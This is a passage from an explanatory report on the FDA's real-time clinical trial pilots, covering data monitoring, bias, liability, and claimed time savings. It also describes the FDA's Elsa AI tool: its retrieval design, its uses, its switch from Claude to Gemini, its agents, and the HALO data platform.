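A DMC and the FDA could reach different conclusions because they have different data. Suppose ten patients in a blinded trial are hospitalized with pneumonia. The FDA's feed leaves out the treatment groups, so its reviewers see ten cases of a dangerous infection and begin to worry. The DMC can see that five of the patients are on the drug and five on the placebo, so it has less reason to worry. If nine were on the drug and one on the placebo, the DMC would worry, while the FDA might attribute all ten cases to the disease being treated.

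Either the FDA or the sponsor can legally stop a trial. The FDA can impose a hold even if the data monitoring committee (DMC) recommends continuing. The sponsor can stop for its own reasons, and the agency can't make it continue. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, the FDA's draft guidance advises sponsors to act immediately if a DMC raises a safety concern that might end the trial, and to talk to the agency before suspending anything. The committee's concerns can therefore reach the FDA, but the agency has not published a procedure for raising its own concerns with a committee in the real-time trials.

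Written escalation rules could settle who acts when a safety signal appears. Renita Hite of Novotech, a contract research organisation, told Potter that before the first patient enrols, sponsors should agree on who reviews each signal and how large a change requires escalation. For the pneumonia cases, a rule might state that after the fifth admission the FDA asks the chair of the data monitoring committee to compare the groups, and that the chair answers within three days without giving the sponsor the numbers. Chew and Hauke want such rules to be binding, with any later change documented, justified and agreed by the sponsor and the FDA. These are proposals, and the FDA has not published escalation rules for either trial.

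In early trials without a data monitoring committee (DMC), the FDA would take on a role similar to the committee's. Tobolowsky and Valentine present this as a problem, though it could also be better than having no outside body follow the results. To do the job well, the FDA would need something like a DMC's charter, which defines what the committee reviews and when.

### How early knowledge changes a trial

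Early results can affect a trial even if nobody decides to change it. Suppose word spread during the randomised part of TRAVERSE that several patients had relapsed after stopping treatment. Doctors might start ordering extra scans for the others in that group and find relapses sooner than in patients still taking acalabrutinib, so stopping treatment would look worse than it is.

FDA cancer reviewers have seen this kind of damage in open-label trials without a live feed. According to Citeline's *Overall Survival Data Collection Can Help Mitigate Bias In Open-Label Studies*, they discussed trials of Amgen's Lumakras and Novartis' Pluvicto in which patients or doctors apparently came to believe that one treatment was better. This belief biases a trial if patients assigned to the less popular treatment drop out. The reviewers' suggestions included limiting enrolment at hospitals with many dropouts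 and having outside radiologists judge scans as they come in, without knowing which treatment each patient received. An open-label design therefore avoids the problem of the blinded sponsor but makes it more important to restrict who hears about the results.

Investors may also react to a safety signal. A small company may depend on a single drug, and its share price can collapse after a clinical hold. Chew and Hauke worry that an FDA question about an unconfirmed signal could have a similar effect if the company felt obliged to disclose it, even though the signal might turn out to be a hospital's typing error. They want the FDA to distinguish clearly between routine questions, unverified signals and formal action, and to be able to announce quickly that a signal was false. The agency has adopted neither idea. The AstraZeneca and Amgen trials are unlikely to show how serious this problem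 is, because both companies have many products on the market.

### Advising on a trial and then judging it

If FDA reviewers follow a trial for two years and repeatedly agree that it should continue, they may find it harder to reject the drug at the end. Tobolowsky and Valentine warn sponsors that "you only get one chance to make a first impression", and a few bad early signals might also leave reviewers suspicious of a drug whose full results are good.

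The FDA already advises sponsors on trial design and later judges the results, so some of this conflict is old. But reviewers normally give most of their advice before they know how patients are doing. King & Spalding report that, in its draft DMC guidance, the FDA says a DMC should not decide whether individual patients have reached an endpoint, because its members may have seen the results by treatment group. The same reasoning suggests that FDA staff who follow a live feed should not later settle disputed cases in the marketing application.

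The agency could assign one team to watch the feed and another to judge the application. This would take more staff time, which Woodcock says is already too scarce, and the second team would know the drug less well. The FDA could instead receive only safety signals during the trial, which would take less staff time. Chew and Hauke suggest this as a first step for small companies, but it would help with any sponsor, because reviewers who hadn't watched evidence of the drug's benefits build up would have less reason to become attached to it. The FDA has announced neither arrangement, and its two trials are set up to report efficacy as well as safety.

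Formal meetings give sponsors a chance to answer the agency's concerns. Jeremy Walsh said real-time data might eventually make some of these meetings unnecessary. Tobolowsky and Valentine disagree strongly. They have often seen sponsors and the FDA resolve an unfavourable agency response to data by talking. A data feed that raises more questions would seem to require more meetings.

| Safeguard | Status in early December 2026 |
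|---|---|
| Signal criteria agreed with the sponsor in advance | Adopted for both trials, but the criteria are not public |
| Routine submissions continue alongside the feed | Adopted for now |
| Open-label design | True of TRAVERSE, but not an FDA requirement |
| Time to verify non-urgent signals before anyone acts | Proposed by Chew and Hauke |
| Written escalation rules | Proposed by Hite and by Chew and Hauke |
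| Separate FDA teams for monitoring and final review | Not announced |

### What participants are told

US rules require a consent form to explain how far the trial will keep a participant's records confidential, and to mention that the FDA may inspect them. A patient who signs the form probably imagines an inspector visiting the hospital, not software that searches their chart throughout the trial and reports certain events within days.

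Patients in TRAVERSE joined well over a year before the feed began, so their original consent forms are unlikely to have described it. The hospitals may have asked them to sign a new form, or the ethics boards may have decided that the old wording about sharing data with the sponsor's contractors and the FDA was broad enough. AstraZeneca, the hospitals and the FDA haven't said which. The FDA's press release and request for information don't mention consent. BIO, the biotechnology trade group, has asked whether consent forms should disclose the use of AI, Al-Faruque reported.

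Even if the law does not require a new form, the hospitals should explain the feed, and a paragraph would be enough. It could say which company's software reads the record, what leaves the hospital and who receives it. It should also warn participants that nobody is watching the feed to rescue them. According to Eglovitch, Makary said FDA regulators could see "in real time exactly what is happening" with agreed signals. A patient who took that literally and developed a fever at home might wait for someone to call.

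### Who is liable for a missed alert

The feed does not relieve anyone of an existing duty. If the software misses a case of liver failure, the investigator still has to treat the patient and report the event, and the sponsor still has to review the safety information it receives. The danger is that a busy coordinator will assume the software has already sent the report.

A sponsor can transfer some of its regulatory obligations to a contractor, but only in writing, and it keeps any that the document does not describe. If Paradigm has accepted part of AstraZeneca's safety reporting in this way, regulators could hold Paradigm responsible for that part. If Paradigm only supplies software, its responsibility to AstraZeneca depends mainly on their contract, which is not public. An injured patient could sue the hospital, the sponsor or Paradigm for negligence, but would have to show that the missed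 alert made the injury worse. US rules forbid consent forms from releasing the sponsor or the hospital from liability for negligence.

The feed would also leave a record of what each party received and when, which could help either side in court. Under the regulation in the eCFR, a safety report or other information that a sponsor submits is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm. The provision probably covers signals that Paradigm sends on a sponsor's behalf, but it was written in 2010 without such an arrangement in mind.

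Suing the FDA would be harder, because US law generally protects federal agencies from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgement, and whether to halt a trial on incomplete evidence is usually such a decision. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine that federal regulators had licensed and released, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not apply when officials ignore a mandatory rule. A binding rule requiring reviewers to respond to a life-threatening signal within, for example, 24 hours would protect participants better than an informal promise, but it would also make the agency easier to sue if a reviewer missed the deadline. The FDA may therefore have a reason to keep its escalation rules vague.

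## Whether earlier data shorten drug development

The FDA hopes that real-time signals will shorten or remove the pause between phases, making trials "continuous". But they can shorten only the part of the pause that sponsors spend waiting for the agency, and much of the rest has other causes.

### The savings claimed

Makary named no study for the figure of 45% "dead time". He also said the share had grown from 25% to 35% before reaching 45%, according to Xtalks' *FDA launches real time clinical trials pilot to cut drug development timelines*. Walsh's estimate was a hope rather than a measurement; Axios quoted him as saying "there is opportunity to shave off" 20 to 40% of a trial's total time. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by BioSpace, expected real-time trials to "compress drug development timelines" and help companies reach higher peak sales, but gave no number. Paradigm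 Health (2026) has an obvious reason to advertise a large saving but was more careful than the officials, saying only in a June press release that cost and time savings would depend on the trials selected.

Published figures for the gaps between trials are well below 45%. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* puts them at 17 months per drug programme in 2024, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them. The institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025, which would make them about 20 months. Clinical development as a whole took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), so the gaps took up about a sixth of it. Leaving out a year for the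 FDA's final review would raise the share only to about 19%.

*Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021), a study by Tufts University researchers, examined the gap between Phase 2 and Phase 3 for drugs approved from 2008 to 2018, excluding those that went through faster FDA programmes. It found that 82% of these drugs had a gap, which averaged 17 months. In the other 18%, Phase 3 began before Phase 2 had finished. The average gap grew from 12 months in the first half of the period to 21.6 months in the second, so Makary had some reason to say the problem was getting worse. The researchers could not reliably measure the gap between Phase 1 and Phase 2, the one most relevant to the FDA's plans for early-phase trials.

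Other data suggest that the phases often overlap. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimated that Phase 1 lasts 27.8 months on average but that Phase 2 starts 16.6 months after Phase 1 does. One phase can include several trials, and a sponsor may start the next phase while a minor trial or long-term follow-up continues. These averages are hard to reconcile with a programme in which no trial is running for nearly half the time.

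### Which parts a live feed could shorten

| Part of development | Typical duration | Could a live feed shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing hospitals and signing contracts | Often several months | No |
| Enrolment, treatment and follow-up | Most of each phase. The phases average 27.8, 34.0 and 38.0 months | Only if the trial stops early |
| Cleaning and analysing the data | Weeks to several months | Partly |
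| Waiting for the FDA meeting after Phase 2 | The FDA's goal is 70 days from the request | Possibly |
| All exchanges with regulators, and finishing the Phase 3 protocol | 4 to 5 months at one company | Partly |
| Scaling up manufacturing | Months to years | No |
| FDA review of the marketing application | 16.2 months on average, including the sponsor's replies | Possibly, if the feed covers the main trials |

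The phase and review averages come from Sertkaya and Berger, and the four to five months from a company that the Tufts team interviewed.

AstraZeneca enrolled TRAVERSE's 108 patients in about seven months and expects the trial to end four years after the last patient joined. Nearly all of that time is treatment and follow-up. If a patient relapses three years after stopping acalabrutinib, observing the relapse takes three years of follow-up, however quickly the software reports it.

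Enrolment is the largest opportunity to shorten trials, according to the IQVIA Institute. Sending results to the FDA in real time does not help find patients. Paradigm also sells software that helps find them, but a hospital can use it without sending the FDA any data.

US rules also make sponsors wait for the FDA less than the agency's argument implies. A sponsor that applies to test a drug in people has to wait 30 days before starting the first trial. It can start later trials under the same application as soon as it has sent the FDA the protocol and an ethics board has approved it. The meeting with the FDA at the end of Phase 2 is optional, but most sponsors want one because a Phase 3 trial is expensive and they would like to know beforehand whether the FDA will accept its design.

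Executives told the Tufts team that slow exchanges with regulators were one of four main causes of the gap. They also blamed late or incomplete advice from outside experts, slow agreement within the company, and failure to plan for later needs such as manufacturing. One executive said that large trials should use the version of the drug that the company will sell, and that scaling up its production "can take months or even years".

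According to Clinical Trials Arena, a sponsor's staff often cannot design the next protocol or approach contractors until the company has decided whether to continue with the drug. In an open-label trial, the sponsor can usually follow the results as they arrive, so also sending them to the FDA helps the company decide only if it would otherwise hesitate because it doesn't know what the agency thinks.

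### An example with 36 months

Suppose one phase and the pause after it take 36 months, divided as in the table below. These durations are assumed but not unusual.

| Part | Now | Both waits halved | Both waits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing hospitals | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Enrolment | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Follow-up | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cleaning and analysis | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Waiting for FDA meetings | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
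| Writing the next protocol | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total months | 36 | 32.5 | 29 |
| Saving | | 10% | 19% |

Cleaning the data and waiting for meetings take seven of the 36 months. Removing both would save 19%, just below Walsh's range. Enrolment and follow-up would still take 21 months. Halving the two waits, which is more realistic, would save 10%, as would recruiting patients 30% faster.

To save 40%, the sponsor would have to cut more than 14 months. In this example, only 15 months (42% of the total) pass without anyone enrolling or following patients. The sponsor would have to eliminate almost all of them, including the time needed to prepare hospitals and write the next protocol. Makary may have reached 45% by counting in a similar way, but a feed of results could shorten less than half of this time.

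Even the 19% saving assumes that no other work delays the next phase. Suppose the sponsor needs nine months after follow-up to scale up manufacturing. This adds no delay at present, because analysis, meetings and the next protocol already take ten months. If the feed cut those ten months to three, the next phase would still have to wait nine months for the drug, so the sponsor would save one month, or 3%.

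### Real-Time Oncology Review

The FDA has tried before to save time by getting trial data earlier. In February 2018 it began Real-Time Oncology Review (RTOR), which lets companies send the main results of a cancer trial before the rest of the marketing application is ready. Assembling a full application usually takes several months, and RTOR lets reviewers start work during that time.

FDA's *Real-Time Oncology Review (RTOR)* (2023) describes a program that, despite its name, begins only after a trial's database has been locked. The agency asks for the top-line results and datasets first and recommends sending everything in at most four parts. Its official deadline for a decision does not change and is counted from the arrival of the last part. To qualify, a drug should look substantially better than existing treatments, the trial's endpoints should be easy to interpret, and nothing in the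 application should be likely to need a longer review. RTOR reviewers therefore work with clean data on promising drugs, which is easier than reviewing live data from an ongoing trial would be.

RTOR seems to have saved little time. *Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency* (Gao, Roberts and Guy, 2022) compared the 16 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved in 2020. The five that used RTOR took an average of 6 months from the last part of the application to approval, and the other 11 took 6.48 months. This two-week difference may not be due to RTOR at all, because all five RTOR drugs also had priority review, which shortens the FDA's deadline. The nine drugs that had priority review but not RTOR averaged 6.03 months.

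The comparison is small, and the FDA chose the drugs for RTOR instead of assigning them at random. The authors all worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, which had used RTOR several times and had no obvious reason to play down its benefits. They found that RTOR took a lot of staff time, especially in the 12 weeks after the company first saw the results, and left less time to answer the FDA's questions.

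Other estimates are more favourable. Pink Sheet's *Real-Time Oncology Review Speeds Supplements At US FDA* counted 72 RTOR approvals and found that they consistently came before the FDA's deadline. The margin ranged from two weeks for new drugs with priority review to 1.8 months for other priority applications, such as new uses of drugs already on sale. An industry expert at a discussion reported by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, estimated the benefit at two months. But beating the deadline is weak evidence that RTOR speeds approval, since the nine priority drugs that did not use it in 2020 were also approved about two months ahead of the FDA's eight-month goal.

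Even two months is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug. *Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals* (Mooghali, Mohammad and colleagues, 2024) found that 76 of 363 cancer approvals between 2018 and 2023 used RTOR. The main trials took a median of 40.1 months for the traditional approvals and 69.4 months for the accelerated approvals, which the FDA grants on early evidence such as tumour shrinkage. Two months is 5% of the first figure and 3% of the second.

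Mooghali and colleagues were more concerned that 33 of the 61 traditional approvals rested entirely on surrogate endpoints, and that the FDA rarely required a later study to confirm that those drugs helped patients. RTOR may not have caused this reliance on surrogates, because cancer trials outside the programme use them too.

A live feed starts earlier than RTOR and could in principle save more time. It could also reveal problems while the sponsor can still fix them, such as a trial not collecting data the FDA will want. But RTOR's record suggests that giving reviewers data sooner does not by itself produce a much earlier decision.

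### Trials that merge phases

Janet Woodcock, the former FDA official who called real-time trials "an extremely modest tool", told Potter that seamless Bayesian designs, which reduce the delays between phases, might save more time than regulators viewing data continuously.

A seamless trial combines two phases under one protocol. In a Phase 2/3 version, the sponsor might give three groups of patients different doses, choose the best dose at a planned interim analysis, and continue enrolling at the same hospitals. This design avoids much of the second round of contracts and site preparation, which a live data feed does not reduce. But the sponsor has to plan the large trial before it has the results of the small one, and the statisticians have to account for the interim choice of dose in their analysis.

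Cancer researchers have merged trial phases without a live data feed to the FDA. Merck's KEYNOTE-001 trial of pembrolizumab began in 2011 as a small Phase 1 study and grew to more than 1,200 patients as researchers added new groups. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for melanoma in 2014. AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug osimertinib received accelerated approval even faster, 984 days after testing in people began. Its first trial went from finding a dose to a Phase 2 extension with 201 patients, and a second trial added 210. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) analysed 405 drugs and found that osimertinib had the shortest development time, compared with a median of 8.3 years.

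These examples cannot show how much time merging phases saves. Both drugs shrank tumours in many patients, so the FDA could accept small trials without a comparison group. A weaker drug in the same design would have needed more patients and longer follow-up. After adjusting for other FDA programmes, Brown and colleagues found that accelerated approval was associated with 3.0 years less development time (uncertainty range 1.5 to 4.5 years). Part of that difference probably reflects the choice of endpoint, because doctors can measure a tumour long before they know how long patients live.

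In the same study, priority review shortened the FDA's own review by 103 days but had no clear effect on total development time. The authors note that their data may have been too limited to detect one, but three months is also a small part of a process that takes eight years.

Sertkaya and Berger give a much lower estimate for a related approach, adaptive designs. This broad category includes many seamless trials, and answers from a panel of experts implied that it would save only 1.6% of the time. The experts expected a greater benefit from better decisions, with a 19.2% increase in the probability that a drug advances. These are opinions about adaptive designs in general, so they don't refute Woodcock, but they suggest that redesigning trials may help more by avoiding failures than by saving time.

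### Is time spent on cleaning and meetings wasted?

Tobolowsky and Valentine see value in the data cleaning and meetings that the example above treats as pure delay. They argue that preparing the data is crucial to their quality, and that discussing them with the FDA is "time well spent", especially for rare diseases, where results are seldom clear-cut. Meetings take time mainly because scientists have to evaluate the evidence, and a faster data feed would not do that for them. The two lawyers are paid to advise companies on such meetings, but the drug industry seems to agree with them. Al-Faruque reported that PhRMA, the main US trade group for large drug companies, asked the FDA to confirm that its wider pilot would neither delay nor replace standard meetings.

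A rough calculation suggests that waiting for an FDA meeting can save time. If a sponsor waits three months for a meeting before starting a 38-month Phase 3 trial, the wait saves time on average as long as the FDA's advice lowers the chance of having to repeat the trial by more than eight percentage points (3 ÷ 38). Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a meeting lowers that risk, but eight points seems a modest reduction. Mistakes at the end also cause long delays. In Brown and colleagues' study, drugs that failed to win approval in the first round of review took 1.8 years longer to develop.

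Several executives in the Tufts interviews thought that companies ask regulators for more advice than they need between phases. Familiarity can also reduce the need for discussion. Vertex's earlier cystic fibrosis drugs each took more than 2,000 days to develop, but its fourth approval, a combination containing the new drug elexacaftor, took 1,043. Brown and colleagues attribute the shorter time to experience and reduced regulatory uncertainty. A reviewer who has followed a trial for a year might similarly need less explanation at the end.

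The case for cutting data-cleaning time is stronger, because staff can do much of the cleaning while the trial is still running. Renita Hite of Novotech told Potter that sponsors would have to supply signals that are "accurate, complete, and available much earlier." Paradigm's Kent Thoelke expects quality checks to move closer to the patient's visit, according to Schell. If a hospital resolves a question about a fever the same week, it doesn't have to reconstruct the event a year later. Earlier checks could shorten the final clean-up by weeks or months, but staff would still have to do the work, and a sponsor could check data early without a feed to the regulator.

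### What sponsors hope to gain

Saving a few weeks can be worth millions of dollars to a company. Brown and colleagues estimated the value of time from the market price of priority review vouchers, which make the FDA's deadline about 120 days earlier and sold for $100 million or more, or nearly $1 million a day. At that rate, the two weeks that RTOR may have saved would be worth over $10 million, even though they make little difference to the length of a ten-year programme.

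Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus* analyses all 20 comments that drug companies submitted to the FDA's request for information. Every company supported the shift to real-time review, but their support does not show that it saves time. The analysis also comes from Paradigm Health, which sells the platform used in both proof-of-concept trials, and companies that saw no use for the idea had little reason to comment. The 20 companies were a small part of the response, as almost 240 organisations and individuals had commented by July.

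Paradigm's analysis found that companies saw less value in real-time review for small first-in-human studies, where doctors already watch each patient closely. This is its most believable finding, because it does not help Paradigm's sales. Such small studies are a large part of the early-phase testing that the FDA wants to speed up, and other changes may save more time in them. The FDA says companies could save six to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first trial in people requires.

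Paradigm also told the FDA that the initiative would improve communication, because sponsors and regulators have to agree on endpoints and signals before a trial starts. Of all the strategies Sertkaya and Berger's experts considered, better FDA review and interactions with companies reduced the expected cost of a new drug the most, by 27.1%, while electronic health records were among the least useful, at 13.6%. If they are right, agreeing early on what to measure could save more than the real-time data feed itself.

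Faster decisions can also be worse. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, a research centre at Duke University, cautioned the FDA that not every decision benefits from speed. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, said of the government's wider plans that faster regulation cannot fix the poor trial designs sponsors often produce. QuantHealth sells help with trial design, but the Tufts interviews support his complaint. Executives told Tufts that Phase 2 trials often fail to collect the information needed to choose a dose or endpoint for Phase 3, even though a typical Phase 2 trial now generates 2.2 million data points.

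## How Elsa works and how many FDA staff use it

The FDA hopes real-time trials will bring it results sooner, while Elsa is meant to help the agency's staff read and write documents. Makary was "blown away" by a pilot of generative AI with scientific reviewers, according to FDA (2025), and set a deadline of 30 June 2025 for extending it to the whole agency. Elsa became available to all staff on 2 June, four weeks early.

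### From a question to an answer

Elsa runs on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The model produces an answer by repeating this prediction, adding one piece of text each time. A reviewer who asks what a clinical hold is will probably get a good explanation, because the training text contained many of them.

The same method works badly for a question about a new drug. If a reviewer asks how many patients in a confidential application had liver failure, the training text cannot contain the answer, but the model may still produce a plausible number. The model also has no information about events after its training. Some employees noted at the launch that Elsa's training data ended in April 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), so the model alone could not describe guidance the agency had issued since then.

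Staff can avoid both problems by supplying the documents. In *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, Chew and Yang (2026) describe Elsa as a retrieval-augmented generation system. They say the consulting firm Deloitte built it and that it grew out of an earlier FDA tool, CDER-GPT. Both are lawyers who take their technical details from press reports, but the parts they list are standard for this kind of system.

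A typical retrieval-augmented generation system splits the documents into short passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the reviewer's question into a list in the same way and looks for the passages with the most similar lists. It then gives the language model the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them.

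A common measure of closeness is q·p / (|q||p|), where q is the list of numbers for the question and p is the list for a passage. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, with two numbers per list, a question at (3, 4) scores 0.96 against a passage at (4, 3) and 0 against a passage at (4, −3). Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per list. The FDA has not published which measure Elsa uses.

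A citation lets the reviewer open the passage and check the answer, though the model can still misread what it cites. The search can also miss a relevant passage, such as the one table that reports liver failure, in which case the model never receives it. Search is especially poorly suited to counting, because it returns only a few closely matching passages and a correct count might need every relevant one. A short program that goes through the trial's dataset is more reliable than a text search for questions such as how many patients had a fever.

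How much reviewers can trust Elsa's answers depends on how they use it. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told RAPS that Elsa had to cite documents when staff worked with a document library, but that without one it could hallucinate "just like any other large language model".

### What staff use it for

In its launch announcement, the FDA listed summarising adverse events to support drug safety assessments among Elsa's tasks. Adverse event reports often include a free-text account of what happened to the patient, and a language model can condense hundreds of these into a page. The summary may help a reviewer decide which cases to read in full, but for the reasons above it is a poor way to count them. Walsh told RAPS that staff also use Elsa to remove confidential details from adverse event reports before the FDA publishes them.

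Another task is comparing labels, the official documents for doctors on how to use a drug and what its risks are. Ordinary software can mark every word that differs between two labels, but a language model can also suggest whether two differently worded warnings mean the same thing. This would save time when most of the changes are trivial.

The agency was also using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols. It did not say how, but a reviewer might ask Elsa whether a protocol states when doctors must stop giving the drug, or how the protocol differs from the sponsor's previous trial. Retrieval works well for both questions because the answer is usually in one or two places.

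Elsa can also write code. The FDA gave the example of code for databases of nonclinical data, meaning results from laboratory and animal studies. Staff can test code by running it on data for which they already know the right result.

Elsa's least explained use is in choosing which factories and other facilities to inspect first. The FDA said it was using Elsa to identify "high-priority inspection targets" but did not publish the data or criteria. Elsa might only summarise a facility's past violations for a person who then chooses, or it might help to rank facilities, which would matter much more to the companies. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Steven Musser, an associate commissioner for food, as seeing little use for AI during an inspection, because an inspector would find it hard to absorb the information on the spot. Musser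 thought AI was better at spotting unusual patterns in imports.

According to RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly*, Makary said reviewers mostly used Elsa as a checklist, to make sure an application was complete before they reviewed it. That is a more modest use than the launch announcement suggested, and a sensible one for an imperfect tool, because the reviewer can look for any study Elsa reports as missing. One reviewer described a slightly more demanding use to RAPS (2025): uploading test reports, asking questions about them and comparing them with international technical standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found "two minor mistakes", but did not say out of how many.

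### The change from Claude to Gemini

Elsa originally used Claude, a model from Anthropic. In the months after the launch, the FDA released versions 2.0 and 3.0, which *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes as incremental upgrades. The largest change to the model came later, from a dispute unrelated to drug review.

Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without restrictions, because it was concerned about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The following Monday, HHS, the FDA's parent department, told its employees they could no longer log in to Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop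 Using Anthropic’s Claude* reported that staff could still reach it through Elsa that day, but that a banner on an internal FDA website said Google's Gemini, already available in Elsa, would become "the primary model going forward".

One anonymous FDA employee told NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work, and that losing it would wipe out 18 months of effort. That effort included a year of training reviewers to write prompts. This is one person's opinion, and the employee had not yet seen how Gemini would perform as the main model. Fierce Biotech asked the department how the ban would affect the FDA's work, but had received no answer when it published *HHS bans Claude AI tool*.

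Switching from Claude to Gemini may take less engineering than Chew and Yang suggest. They argue that the agency would have to rebuild and revalidate the whole retrieval system, but it could keep its document store and embedding model and send the retrieved passages to Gemini instead. If it also replaced the embedding model, it would have to convert every document again, because different embedding models produce lists of numbers that cannot be compared with each other. The FDA would have to retest the system in either case, since an instruction that makes one model cite its sources carefully may work less well on another. The FDA does not appear to have published a comparison of Claude and Gemini on its own tasks.

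The lawyers' more practical worry is about drugs under review when the FDA changes models. If reviewers used Claude for half of an application and Gemini for the rest, the official record could contain inconsistent analyses, which a company might use to challenge the decision in court. The lawyers advise sponsors to ask the FDA which model it is using on their submissions.

A federal court paused the order on 26 March. In response, the government's purchasing agency restored Anthropic's technology to its earlier status (GSA, 2026), which made Claude available again but did not require any agency to return to it. In late April, Government Executive reported that the FDA was using both Claude and Gemini, though not necessarily both within Elsa. A month later, Athni wrote that Elsa had moved from Claude to Gemini. Gemini is therefore probably the main model now, but the FDA did not name a model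 when it announced Elsa 4.0.

Elsa seems to have moved from Amazon's cloud to Google's, as well as changing models. At the launch, the FDA described a "high-security GovCloud environment", which Chew and Yang identify as Amazon's cloud service for government. In May 2026, the FDA said that Elsa was on Google's cloud at the FedRAMP High level, the strictest of the US government's standard security ratings for cloud services. Athni places even the first version on Google's cloud, but Amazon's is more likely because GovCloud is the name of Amazon's service. Chew and Yang had also suggested that the switch to Gemini might require a change of cloud.

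The FDA says the models in both clouds do not train on what staff enter or on data that companies submit. The model must still process a confidential document to answer a question about it, but the document does not change the model and so cannot turn up later in an answer to someone else. Walsh said some people in industry had asked the agency to train on their data, and he thought the idea might be worth discussing later.

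### Agents and HALO

On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all employees access to agentic AI. An agent carries out a series of steps and uses the result of each to choose the next, whereas a chatbot answers one request at a time. To prepare for a meeting with a sponsor, for example, an agent might find the company's questions, search for the agency's earlier advice on them and draft a briefing. Possible uses include meeting management, reviews before approval, safety monitoring afterwards, and inspections (FDA, 2025). The agency also held a two-month contest for staff to build agents, with demonstrations planned for January 2026.

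An agent's mistakes accumulate over several steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes five steps without an error only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A person who checks each step can catch an early mistake before it affects later steps, but checking uses up some of the time the agent saves. The FDA made the agents optional and said they included human oversight. A spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said that agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*.

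Elsa 4.0, released on 6 May 2026, includes custom agents. It can also draw charts, take dictation, analyse numerical data and convert scanned pages into searchable text, which helps with old paper files. It has a new web search too. The FDA says that Elsa can use "refreshed secure web data" but "is not connected to the internet", which probably means that it searches stored copies of web pages that the agency updates from time to time. In June 2025, Walsh had doubted that Elsa would ever have real-time internet access, because a connected system that had been given sensitive documents might leak proprietary information.

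On the same day, the FDA announced HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that combines more than 40 systems for applications and submissions. The FDA has begun connecting HALO to Elsa so that staff can query the agency's data directly, instead of having to upload documents to each chat as they did before. Walsh said, "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," but the connection was still unfinished at the time, since he said in the same statement that Elsa would "soon" become the main way into the FDA's systems.

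Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who may need earlier internal submissions, clearances of similar devices, trial results and malfunction reports. These are in different systems, but the reviewer could search them together with HALO. Searching a larger collection also makes the software more likely to retrieve the wrong passage, perhaps one about another company's similar device, so each citation has to clearly identify the product.

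It is unclear whether such a search can cover more than one of the FDA's centres, which separately handle drugs, devices, vaccines and other products. Sridhar Mantha, then the FDA's acting chief information officer, told the meeting that Eglovitch covered that HALO keeps the data "compartmentalized and segmented by center". The implant reviewer would find most of the material within the device centre, but a reviewer of an implant that releases a drug might need records from two centres, and Mantha did not say whether Elsa could search both.

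Elsa 4.0 appears to be the latest version. The FDA's page on its use of AI, updated in November 2026, is titled *FDA and Super Intelligence* because of an executive order. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence (FDA, 2026).

### Does Elsa process signals from the two trials?

No public source shows that Elsa is used in the real-time trials. When the FDA announced the two proof-of-concept trials, it said it had received AstraZeneca's signals through Paradigm Health but did not describe a role for Elsa. Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026) discusses Amgen's trial, Elsa and HALO together, but only to argue that more data will require better AI tools throughout the agency. Walsh said the FDA planned to use AI to help identify important signals, but did not name the tool.

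Data from the trials could reach Elsa indirectly. A reviewer could copy a signal into a chat with Elsa, for instance to ask whether earlier trials of the drug had reported the same reaction. The routine submissions from both trials might also become searchable through HALO. If the FDA connected the feed to Elsa, it would add a second language model to a process in which Paradigm's models have already interpreted the hospital record. Reviewers would then need to know whether Elsa or Paradigm's models had produced a given statement.

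### The figure of over 80%

The claim that more than 80% of FDA staff use AI seems to come from a talk Walsh gave at the Google Cloud Next conference in April 2026. According to Government Executive, Walsh said the agency had "a generative AI adoption rate of more than 80%", with some centres above 90%. The figure therefore counts users of any generative AI tool, not just Elsa. Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* notes that HHS had given all its employees ChatGPT in September 2025. Staff could also use Gemini.

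| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 1% of the workforce | Regular use of generative AI | Walsh, in April 2026 |
| June 2025 | About 6,000 people a week | Use of Elsa | Walsh |
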